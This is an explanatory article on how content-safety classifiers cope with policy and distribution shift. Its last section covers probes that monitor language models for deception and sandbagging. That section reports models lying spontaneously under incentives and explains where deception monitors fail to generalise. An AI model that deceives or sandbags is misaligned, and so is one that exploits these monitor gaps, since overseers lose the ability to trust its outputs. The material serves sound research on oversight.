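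5. In use, send each message to the probe for its verdict, and reverse the verdict if its chance of being correct is below 0.5.

In Stage 2, a probe trained on new labels would estimate a 0.20 chance that the "safe" verdict on a B message is correct. RCV would reverse that verdict and block B messages, reducing the error rate from 0.413 to 0.113.

RCV achieves this result because it can use distinctions that are present in the classifier's activations but don't affect its verdict. If the activations were the same for A and B, as with the merged features described earlier, RCV would reverse neither verdict.

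Sandoval and Topcu expected a single calibration for both verdicts to cause errors. Suppose that 90% of messages with a given score get a "safe" verdict, which is correct 45% of the time, and 10% get an "unsafe" verdict, which is correct 85% of the time. A shared calibration estimates each verdict's probability of being correct as 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.49. RCV would reverse all of these verdicts, including the "unsafe" ones that are usually right.

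In the experiments, however, the improvement came from training separate probes. Adding separate calibration changed average accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. One likely reason separate probes help is that signs of harm make a "safe" verdict less likely to be correct but an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be correct, and a single linear probe has difficulty representing both relations. Reversing a verdict when its estimated chance of being correct is below 0.5 amounts to predicting the policy label directly. The comparison with a shared correctness probe therefore doesn't show how much better RCV is than one ordinary probe trained on the new labels.

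### What RCV improved

Sandoval and Topcu tested RCV on the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard and on Beaver, a classifier that produces a single harm score. They used two public datasets of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. GPT-5-Nano labelled every example according to a written policy, and these labels served as the reference. Adherence is the share of final verdicts that match the reference labels.

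| Classifier | Adherence to the judge | Missed unsafe items caught | Safe items blocked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PKU-SafeRLHF* | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.864 → 0.926 | 0.70 | 0.049 → 0.080 | 0.892 → 0.922 |
| WildGuard | 0.906 → 0.932 | 0.38 | 0.120 → 0.067 | 0.917 → 0.923 |
| Beaver | 0.787 → 0.920 | 0.81 | 0.018 → 0.088 | 0.813 → 0.916 |
| *WildGuardMix* | | | | |
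| Llama Guard 3 | 0.923 → 0.943 | 0.35 | 0.041 → 0.026 | 0.950 → 0.946 |
| WildGuard | 0.932 → 0.945 | 0.29 | 0.038 → 0.026 | 0.987 → 0.957 |
| Beaver | 0.898 → 0.933 | 0.55 | 0.005 → 0.028 | 0.903 → 0.938 |

Adherence rose in all six cases, and RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. Training and calibration used about 80% of each dataset, which for PKU-SafeRLHF is about 13,000 labels. That many labels are cheap to get from a language model judge but expensive to get from human annotators.

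The human labels, which were not used in training, support four of the six improvements, some clearly and others only slightly. In the other two cases, agreement with the human labels fell. WildGuard already agreed with them on 98.7% of WildGuardMix, partly because its developers had trained it on some of these items. The judge agreed with them on only 93%, so RCV moved WildGuard's verdicts towards those of a judge that matched the annotators less often. Not every disagreement is a mistake by the judge, because its policy may differ from the annotators' rules.

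The test that most resembled a policy change used a clause that Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned in training. Under this clause, a response that agrees to help with a harmful request is unsafe even if it contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers' recall was about 12 points lower for this clause than for the clauses they had learned. RCV raised recall for this clause to within 1.8 points of recall for the learned clauses, but a gap remained on WildGuardMix.

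For Beaver, the probe was no better at finding missed violations of this clause than other missed violations. Detection improved more for this clause only because Beaver had missed more of its violations. The training labels also included the clause from the start, so the test shows that probes can learn a different policy, but not how quickly they could adapt to a revision.

### RCV's drift signal and repair loop

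The probes' scores can also be monitored without new labels. If the scores are calibrated for current traffic, their average over all "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are correct. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor tracks how often the score falls below 0.5 and below 0.95 for each type of verdict, and raises an alarm when any of these rates stays above normal for long enough.

This monitor misses the same kind of change as the others. If the operator trained the probes in Stage 1, the average score for "safe" verdicts would be (0.4 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80) / 0.9 = 0.88. It would still be 0.88 after the policy revision, although only 55% of the verdicts would be correct. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their monitor can miss a change in adherence that leaves the counts unchanged.

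They tested it on changes in the inputs instead. They kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training data, then added one category at a time to traffic checked by Llama Guard 3. The new category's share rose gradually from 0 to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, but also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without a shift. A KS monitor of the classifier's scores also detected all 100 shifts, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms.

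An alarm starts the repair loop:

1. Label 300 messages that match the mix of traffic at the time of the alarm.
2. Retrain and recalibrate the probes with these labels.
3. Test the new probes on 300 other labelled messages.
4. Accept them if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the shift, and the share of safe items blocked is at most 5 points above.
5. Otherwise label 300 more messages and try again, up to four times. If every attempt fails, fine-tune the classifier.

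The loop repaired 79 of the 100 episodes within this budget, 64 of them at the first attempt, using a median of 600 labels. An episode counted as repaired if the new probes passed the test, even if recall did not improve. Recall was higher than with the old probes in 44 of the 79 episodes, the same in 27 and lower in 8. The median improvement was 1.4 points, but each measurement of recall had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Many old probes may have been good enough to pass, and some of the results could be due to chance.

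When Sandoval and Topcu allowed up to 3,720 labels per episode, 87 of the 100 episodes passed. Additional labels barely changed recall in the other 13, which might mean that Llama Guard's activations lack the necessary features. For one of these 13, they fine-tuned the classifier, and it passed. But the original classifier with updated probes also passed when they tested it on 2,820 items instead of 300, so the earlier failure was due to the small test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any features were missing.

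All of these episodes used simulated drift, and the judge's policy stayed the same. The 79% success rate therefore applies to new kinds of input, not to revised labels. After a revision, a company would have to start the loop itself.

### Combining new labels with old ones

New labels are usually much scarcer than old ones, and the old ones can outvote them. Suppose the developer has 10,000 source examples, including 3,000 borderline messages of which 600 are unsafe. If *n* new borderline examples join them and 80% of these are unsafe, the majority changes only when

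(600 + 0.8*n*) / (3,000 + *n*) > 0.5

which requires more than 3,000 new labels. If the developer first removes the old labels for borderline messages, nine new ones are usually enough. Developers therefore need to know which old labels a revision has made out of date. If they don't, they can relabel a sample of the old messages or give the new examples more weight.

Removing all the old labels creates the opposite problem. A classifier retrained only on new borderline messages would see mostly unsafe examples and might learn to block everything, which would give an error rate of 0.497. This loss of earlier abilities is called forgetting. Keeping the old labels for A and C prevents forgetting here, because the revision did not affect those labels.

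Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 examples and checked for forgetting on 1,290 older items. Depending on the run, 4 to 8 verdicts became wrong and 3 to 8 became right, so there was almost no net loss. On traffic from after the shift, recall rose from 76% to 83%, but the share of safe items blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%.

### A new threshold, a correction layer or retraining

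The simplest way to use new labels is to choose a new threshold. This is enough when the classifier still ranks messages in the right order, as in the running example. It requires estimating only one number and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

RCV's experiments show how much a new threshold might achieve on real classifiers. In one comparison, Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's score, which makes the correction much like choosing a new threshold. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised adherence from 0.787 to 0.886, about three quarters of the improvement RCV achieved with the activations. Llama Guard 3 rose only from 0.864 to 0.876, compared with 0.926 for RCV, and WildGuard did not improve. Beaver was mostly too lenient, so a lower threshold corrected many of its errors, while correcting the other two required distinctions that their scores did not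 contain.

When a new threshold is not enough, a correction layer such as RCV can use those distinctions if the operator can read the classifier's activations. Operators who use a classifier through an external service usually cannot. They can instead train a separate classifier on the text or switch to a model that takes the policy as input. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, probes that used only word and character patterns caught 7% to 56% of the missed unsafe items, fewer than RCV in every case.

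The whole classifier needs retraining when its activations don't distinguish messages that the new policy treats differently. An operator can test for this by training a probe on increasing numbers of new labels and measuring its errors on a large separate sample. If errors on the messages whose labels changed stop falling, and careful annotators agree on the correct labels, the activations probably lack the information, although a more flexible probe might find it.

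## How the methods compare when the labels change

Most benchmarks for distribution shift change the inputs but keep the labelling rule fixed, so they cannot show which remedy works after a policy revision. A few studies measure the change in labels separately from the change in inputs. The earliest large ones use tabular census and traffic records, and later ones use moderated posts and images.

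### Benchmarks on census and traffic records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers in one place or year and tested them in another. They trained one classifier on Californian census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it in Puerto Rico. Because they had labels for both places, they could split each loss of accuracy with the method by Cai and colleagues described earlier, which compares old and new labels on a mix of inputs that both distributions share.

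Each input's share of this mix is proportional to P_S(x) P_D(x) / [P_S(x) + P_D(x)]. In the running example, the shares are 0.503 for A, 0.393 for B and 0.105 for C. The old rule's error rises by 0.413 − 0.077 = 0.336 between the source and Stage 2. Changed labels account for 0.393 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.236 of this rise, or 70%. The avoidable loss is larger, at 0.300, because borderline messages make up half of deployment traffic but only 39% of the shared mix. The split therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much new labels could reduce the error.

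Liu and colleagues highlight seven pairs:

| Trained on → tested on | Prediction | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed labels | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Same address a year ago | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi trip of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
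| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last pair is a covariate shift, made by changing the mix of ages within one state. R² measures how well a classifier's accuracy on source data predicts its accuracy in deployment, across many algorithms and settings. It was high when most of the loss was due to the inputs and lower when most was due to the labels, though the lowest value came from a pair where the labels accounted for only 60% of the loss. After a policy revision, a good score on the old test set may likewise be of little help to an operator choosing a classifier.

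In most of the natural shifts, changed labels accounted for over half of the loss. The paper's introduction gives the proportion as 80% of 169 pairs, while its detailed analysis gives 87.2%. The exact figure is uncertain because these percentages differ and the paper describes the 169 pairs both as all the pairs in the chosen settings and as only those that lost more than 8 points.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, testing 200 combinations of settings for each. Methods that reweight or resample source examples by label or group did not clearly improve on XGBoost, the ordinary tree-based classifier they were built on. Distributionally robust methods, which are designed for unfavourable deployment data, were competitive on three of the seven pairs and did worse on the other four. The robust methods did better when the researchers used deployment labels to choose the settings.

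Two remedies that used information about the deployment population were more successful. Liu and colleagues looked for where the labels had changed most. They trained one model on source labels and another on deployment labels, then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two disagreed. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college graduates in occupations such as business and education. Across five types of classifier, adding 250 labelled people from this group helped more than adding 250 random people from Puerto Rico. In the running example, the same procedure would pick out the borderline messages.

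The other remedy was to add a missing input. Liu and colleagues suspected that English proficiency affects income differently in the two places, so they added it from the census records. The loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same addition did not significantly help a classifier moved from California to South Dakota, so which input to add depends on where the classifier will be used.

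*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study last revised in August 2025, tested 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight datasets. Changed labels were still the most common kind of shift, and the robust methods were still no better than ordinary ones. The robust methods' performance depended more on the underlying model and settings than on the size of the shift they prepared for.

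*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) also tested feature mapping. It compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment. The methods included domain-adversarial training, covariance matching, invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training. None of these consistently beat the ordinary classifiers. Some robust methods lost less accuracy under shift but were also less accurate on source data.

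Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues found that source accuracy predicted deployment accuracy well (a correlation of 0.81). Both results can be true because the correlation pools 15 tasks, and a hard task tends to give every method low accuracy on both source and deployment data. TableShift's methods also received no deployment data, not even unlabelled inputs. The feature-mapping methods could therefore align only the groups within the training data, which is a harder test than the one in the running example.

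Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in labels to be rarer for text and images, because the words or pixels contain most of what determines the label. This is plausible while the labelling rule is fixed, but a policy revision can change the label without changing the text. How often labels change in census data is therefore weak evidence of how often they change in moderation. The finding that reweighting fails is more likely to apply to moderation, because weights that depend only on the input do not correct outdated labels.

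### Language-model embeddings and 32 labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested how much a few labels from deployment can help. They used three census tasks and every ordered pair of 51 places (the 50 US states and one territory), which gives 7,650 shifts. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels again explained most of the losses.

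For each pair, the researchers turned 20,000 source records into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". They used a language model to convert each text into an embedding, and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the embedding. They then continued training the network on 32 labelled records from the deployment state. They used another 32 deployment labels to choose the settings for every method, including those without this extra training.

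The first two rows below show how often the network on embeddings was the best method when compared with classifiers that used the original census columns. They count only the pairs in which the best method led by more than one percentage point. The last row compares the network on embeddings with the same kind of network on the original columns, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It covers the 500 pairs per task with the largest changes in labels.

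| | Income | Same address | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings best, no further training | 85% | 78% | 45% |
| Embeddings best, after training on 32 labels | 86% | 86% | 56% |
| Gain from embeddings alone, largest label changes | +2.4 points | +9.9 points | Negative |

Embeddings alone helped on two tasks and hurt performance on the third. The 32 labels helped most on that third task, where they raised macro F1 by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the largest label changes. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs was 1.2 points. One would expect a larger gain on those 500 pairs if the labels were correcting concept shift, because the relation between inputs and labels changed more there and left more to correct.

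Part of any such gain could come from having more labels. To check this, Zeng and colleagues took 64 deployment labels and compared using all of them to choose settings with using half of them for training. Training was clearly better on two tasks but only slightly better on the income task.

These gains required far fewer new labels than the number calculated in the previous section for outweighing the old ones. One reason is that Zeng and colleagues trained on the source data first and then on the 32 new labels alone, so the old labels no longer outnumbered the new ones in the second step. The shifts were also milder than the one in Stage 2, where most borderline messages change labels, so the 5.4-point gain does not show that 32 labels can reverse a rule.

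The researchers also gave the network a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia, which improved some results and worsened others. This is unsurprising, because each network was trained on data from one state, so every training record came with the same description. As with a policy that never varied in training, the network could not learn how a different description should change its predictions.

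Zeng and colleagues conjecture that embeddings work by reducing λ, the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that depends on deployment labels, but they did not measure λ.

### CaseLaw: a revised policy on 50,000 posts

Both the people and the labels change between US states. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the inputs fixed and changed only the policy. A team at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, collected 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators labelled each post as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. Of these posts, 40,000 were for training, 5,000 were for choosing settings and 5,000 were for testing.

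The revised policy added four exemptions:

- sadness or frustration without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship
- constructive views, such as advice on resolving conflicts between men and women
- legal or safety information that isn't tied to real events or controversies
- factual statements about one person that do not generalise to a whole sex

Posts that met an exemption moved to a lower risk level. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts (20%) but left the posts unchanged. It is therefore a clean example of concept shift, although it covers only a change to a more lenient policy.

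CaseLaw classifies a post by comparing it with earlier decisions:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the passages most relevant to moderation, a summary of the main claim, the topic and the style of expression.
2. An embedding model turns this description into a vector.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases.
4. Each retrieved case votes for its current label if it is similar enough to the new post. Every case has its own threshold for this.
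5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. NoteCap, the embedding model and the voting rule stay the same. CaseLaw therefore avoids retraining but still depends on new labels. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 library cases needed a different label.

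In the running example, 20% of the borderline cases in the library are labelled unsafe, so a new borderline message would normally get mostly "safe" votes. Relabelling all the borderline cases raises the unsafe share to 80%, and most votes become "unsafe". But if moderators find and update only 40% of the outdated cases, the unsafe share is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.44, and most borderline messages still pass.

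The main results compare CaseLaw with five alternatives. Precision and recall below are averages over the four risk levels. After the revision, CaseLaw's precision fell slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned language model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%.

These figures suggest that CaseLaw adapts much better than fine-tuning, but that depends on what each method received after the revision. A classifier that received no update would give the same verdicts as before. If the label changes were spread evenly, it would keep 80% of its correct verdicts. At most, all its old mistakes among the changed posts would happen to match the new labels. For the fine-tuned model, recall should then be between

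0.8 × 76.6 = 61.3 and 61.3 + 0.2 × 23.4 = 66.0

The last column of the table gives this range for every method:

| Method | Information after the revision | Recall before | Recall after | Expected recall without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | Policy text | 49.8% | 46.1% | 39.8–49.9% |
| Language model with retrieved examples | Old example labels | 64.9% | 53.8% | 51.9–58.9% |
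| Llama Guard | None, original model | 58.8% | 50.1% | 47.0–55.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | Not stated | 76.6% | 65.6% | 61.3–66.0% |
| Class-RAG | Not stated | 78.6% | 66.1% | 62.9–67.2% |
| CaseLaw | Revised labels in its library | 83.9% | 82.8% | 67.1–70.3% |

Class-RAG is a fine-tuned model that reads the policy and similar examples from an editable library, so it could also have used the revised labels. Lu and colleagues do not state whether they edited its library or retrained the fine-tuned model. All five alternatives scored within the range for a classifier that had not been updated. The ranges are approximate because real label changes are not spread evenly, and a weak update could also produce similar scores. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that CaseLaw would beat a model retrained on the same revised labels.

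The evidence that editing the library works is stronger. Without edits, CaseLaw's recall would probably have fallen to about 70% or less, at least 12 points below its actual result. A fair test of the competing methods would give each the same revised labels and report its cost.

CaseLaw was already the most accurate method before the revision, probably in large part because of NoteCap. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, voting on embeddings of the original text found 64.6% of unsafe posts, while voting on NoteCap's descriptions found 85.2%. Training NoteCap took 100,000 annotated posts. NoteCap also limits which revisions the system can handle. If a new rule depended on a detail that NoteCap leaves out, two posts that need different labels could get nearly the same vector. Relabelling the library would not separate them, just as new labels could not repair the merged features in the section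 on feature mapping.

The size and balance of the library matter too. CaseLaw's macro F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro F1 fell to 69.3%. A large revision can create such an imbalance by moving many cases to the same label.

Lu and colleagues tested their own method, CaseLaw, and only one subject area included a policy change. They also ran it on a public dataset of unsafe prompts and on Reddit comments, but the labels there did not change.

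### Giving the classifier the current policy

Relabelling 8,000 cases takes time, whereas a guard model that reads the policy with each message could in principle apply a revised policy on the day it takes effect. This is the idea behind gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI recommends when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for every risk, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when label quality matters more than speed.

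OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models matched the reference label for every policy when applying several at once. The larger model did so on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI developed it and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model.

These scores look low partly because the measure is strict. With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that applied each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right on about 47% of inputs. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI used its internal policies for this test but had to adapt one to allow for changes since 2022. Neither test compares the models' classifications of the same text before and after a policy revision.

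A guard can accept a policy as input and still have little ability to follow a new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) classifies Llama Guard this way. An operator can tell it to ignore one of its 14 categories of harm, but changing the structure of the categories requires retraining.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether guards follow a changed policy when classifying images. Its test set pairs 265 images with 28 policies for settings such as medical education, gaming and family services. Nearly every image is safe under some policies and unsafe under others. For example, a nude medical photograph may be acceptable on a medical site but not on a family one.

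Three models listed the facts visible in each image, such as whether it shows a weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rules to these facts to create the labels. People who judged a sample of the images without seeing the labels agreed with about nine in ten of them.

A guard can ignore the policy and still reach about 50% accuracy by always blocking or never blocking, because about half of the test cases are unsafe. Song and colleagues therefore also report a Policy Shift Score, which gives credit only for handling cases in which a different policy reverses the correct verdict on the same image. The table gives both measures as percentages. They trained their own guard on the types of policy in the first and third columns but not on those in the other two.

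| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Shift score, familiar policies | Shift score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

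Llama Guard 4 hardly responded to the policy change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did better, but their shift scores were only between 43 and 56, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored much lower. Letting a model reason before it answers also helped, but made it much slower. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the average shift score rose from 4.4 to 17.8, while the time per image rose from 0.09 to 20 seconds.

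Song and colleagues developed PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in two stages. In the first, they shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model could not rely on their position. In the second, they trained it on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other permits it. If s₊ is the model's "unsafe" score under the blocking policy and s₋ its score under the permitting one, the extra loss is

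max(0, *m* − (s₊ − s₋))

The loss is 0 only if the score under the blocking policy is at least *m* higher than the score under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always *m*. CoPE, described earlier, also trains on the same text with opposite labels under different policies.

On new policies, the guard had a higher shift score than Gemini (70.4 compared with 55.9) but lower accuracy (69.9% compared with 78.3%). Its accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on new policies than on familiar ones. Song and colleagues built both the guard and the test. Their policies are precise enough for a program to apply, whereas a written rule about harassment or hatred leaves more to interpretation. In the previous section's text experiments, language models often kept the same verdict when the rule changed.

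In the running example, suppose a guard is given the revised policy and blocks a share *q* of borderline messages. Its Stage 2 error is 0.413 − 0.3*q*, so a guard that blocks 80% of these messages at random has an error of 0.173. This is higher than the 0.113 of a classifier retrained on enough new labels, but much lower than the error from keeping the old rule. An operator could therefore use such a guard while moderators collect labels, and then check whether a retrained classifier is more accurate.

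### The remedies side by side

Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments on safety classifiers compare reweighting, feature mapping and relabelling on a single safety classifier after its labelling rule has changed. TableShift compares reweighting with feature mapping, but on other kinds of data and without relabelling. OpenAI's 2022 moderation experiments compare feature mapping with new labels, but don't include reweighting or a policy revision.

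The running example does allow a direct comparison. The error rates below hold if the estimates are exact and there is enough data. For feature alignment, the mapping must also merge A and B.

| Remedy | Assumption about P(Y\|X) | Data needed from deployment | Error, Stage 1 | Error, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | Unchanged | None | 0.113 | 0.413 |
| Reweighting by input | Unchanged | Unlabelled messages | 0.113 | 0.413 |
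| Label-shift correction | Changes only because label shares change | Unlabelled messages | 0.113 | 0.413 |
| Group-robust training on safe and unsafe groups | Changes only because label shares change | None | 0.413 | 0.113, by luck |
| Feature alignment | Unchanged for each mapped vector | Unlabelled messages | 0.113 | 0.413 |
| Self-training | Old classifier's labels are mostly still right | Unlabelled messages | 0.113 | 0.413 |
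| Reweighting by input and label | May change, if the source contains every pair of input and label | Labelled messages | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| New threshold | May change, if the order of the scores stays right | Labelled messages | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Correction layer such as RCV | May change, if the activations separate the affected messages | Labelled messages | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Retraining on new labels, or editing a case library | May change, if the features separate the affected messages | Labels under the current policy | 0.113 | 0.113 |
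| Guard that reads the policy | May change, if the guard follows the revised text | Policy text | 0.113 | 0.113 if it follows the revision fully, 0.413 if it ignores it |

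## Classifiers that look for misbehaviour by a language model

Developers also train safety classifiers to detect misbehaviour by a language model itself, such as deception, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rule for labelling such misbehaviour usually stays the same after deployment. But real examples are rare, so developers train the classifiers on staged ones, and a feature that identifies staged lies may have little connection with real lies.

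### Staged examples

Most language models seldom lie unless told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9.38% of trials where lying was useful but the prompt did not ask for it, and in 87.50% of trials where the prompt included an instruction to deceive. That prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied far more often than Gemini without the instruction (53.12%) and about as often with it (85.94%).

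At Gemini's rates, a developer who wants 1,000 lies needs about 10,700 trials with an incentive, but only about 1,140 with an instruction. Instructions also make labelling easier, because the developer can label every response to a "lie" prompt as deceptive, whereas someone has to check each response to an incentive.

Developers can also use truthful and deceptive responses that another model wrote. They run these responses through the model they want to monitor and save its activations, although that model did not generate the responses.

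Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained activation probes on instructed lies as follows:

1. Ask a model 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a prompt that requests honest answers and once with a prompt that requests false ones.
2. Label each response by its prompt.
3. Save the activations *z* at the last token of each response.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns weights *w* and a constant *b* so that 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*)) estimates the chance of "deceptive".

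On examples kept out of training, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

### A probe that detects the instruction

In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive", the model had disobeyed and given the correct answer. Kumar's probes scored these examples as deceptive about as reliably as the false answers. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.998 on the correct answers and 1.000 on the false ones.

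The probes had therefore learned to detect instructions to lie in the prompt. Kumar notes that they might also detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. The counts in this comparison are puzzling because the two groups total 400, the size of the whole test set, although only half of the test set should have been labelled deceptive.

A simple formula gives the cost of this confusion. If a probe detects a feature that occurs in a share *a* of deceptive responses and a share *b* of honest ones, and ties count as half, then

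AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2

Suppose half of all prompts tell the model to lie, and the model answers correctly in 38% of those cases. Every lie is then a response to one of these prompts, so *a* = 1. Of the truthful responses, 0.19/0.69 = 28% are also responses to these prompts, so *b* = 0.28. A probe that detects the instruction perfectly has an AUROC of 1.00 for the prompt labels but 0.86 for actual lies. In deployment, if no prompt tells the model to lie, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

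The training data cover only three of the four possible combinations:

| | Truthful answer | Deliberately false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt requests honesty | In the training data, labelled "honest" | Practically absent |
| Prompt requests a lie | In the training data, labelled "deceptive" | In the training data, labelled "deceptive" |

The training data contain no lies told without an instruction to lie, and these are the lies that matter most in deployment. If the input is the full set of activations, this is missing coverage, because there are no examples to compare with later spontaneous lies. For a probe that detects only the instruction, it is concept shift, because the chance of a lie without an instruction was about 0 in training but would be 0.094 for a model that lies as often as Gemini did under an incentive.

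### Spontaneous lies

A probe trained on staged deception can still learn to detect more than the instruction to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In one version, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the prompt gave the model only a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

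| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |

A probe that detected only the instruction would have scored about 0.5 on spontaneous deception, so 0.918 is good evidence of a shared signal. But that score is the best result among several choices of which tokens to use for training and testing. When Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

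The remaining loss, from 0.981 to 0.918, probably comes from missing coverage, but the labels could also contribute, because the instructed labels came from the prompts and the spontaneous ones came from the judge, which agreed with a human on 82 to 85% of 120 responses. Luikham's study is a single-author preprint on one model.

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours on responses obtained in four ways: the model behaved that way naturally, had an incentive to do so, followed an instruction to do so, or read another model's text. The effect of these differences varied by behaviour. Changing the subject or type of task usually reduced the probes' performance more, and deception probes' performance fell the most.

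They also propose a test for behaviours that lack natural examples, in which a developer trains a probe on another model's text and tests it on incentivised responses. Success on this test predicted success on the monitored model's own responses. Based on the results, they expect that probes for deception and sandbagging may fail in real monitoring. The forecast is reasonable, but confirming it for either behaviour would require natural examples of that behaviour.

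Training a probe on another model's text can also produce many false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to select responses for careful checking during training. A probe trained on text by other authors flagged more than half of the truthful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when the threshold was set to catch nearly all lies. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training the probe on the model's own text kept false alarms low at thresholds that caught up to 90% of lies.

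Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Probes trained on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict known facts, worked fairly well on another dataset for Llama models. For Qwen models, they flagged over 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies. If 1% of responses were lies, about 3% of flagged responses would be lies. The definition of a lie was the same in training and use, so these results don't show that the correct label for any response had changed.

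### Rankings that reverse

A 2026 forum post that has not been peer-reviewed describes a larger failure. It reports tests of five Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on three datasets from the safety organisation Apollo Research on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, when classifiers were trained and tested on the same dataset, but it fell to 0.468 over 30 tests in which they were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

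This average includes five tests in which probes trained on roleplaying consistently reversed the ranking on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. The other 25 tests must have averaged about 0.52, so most were probably either close to chance or a mix of results above and below 0.5.

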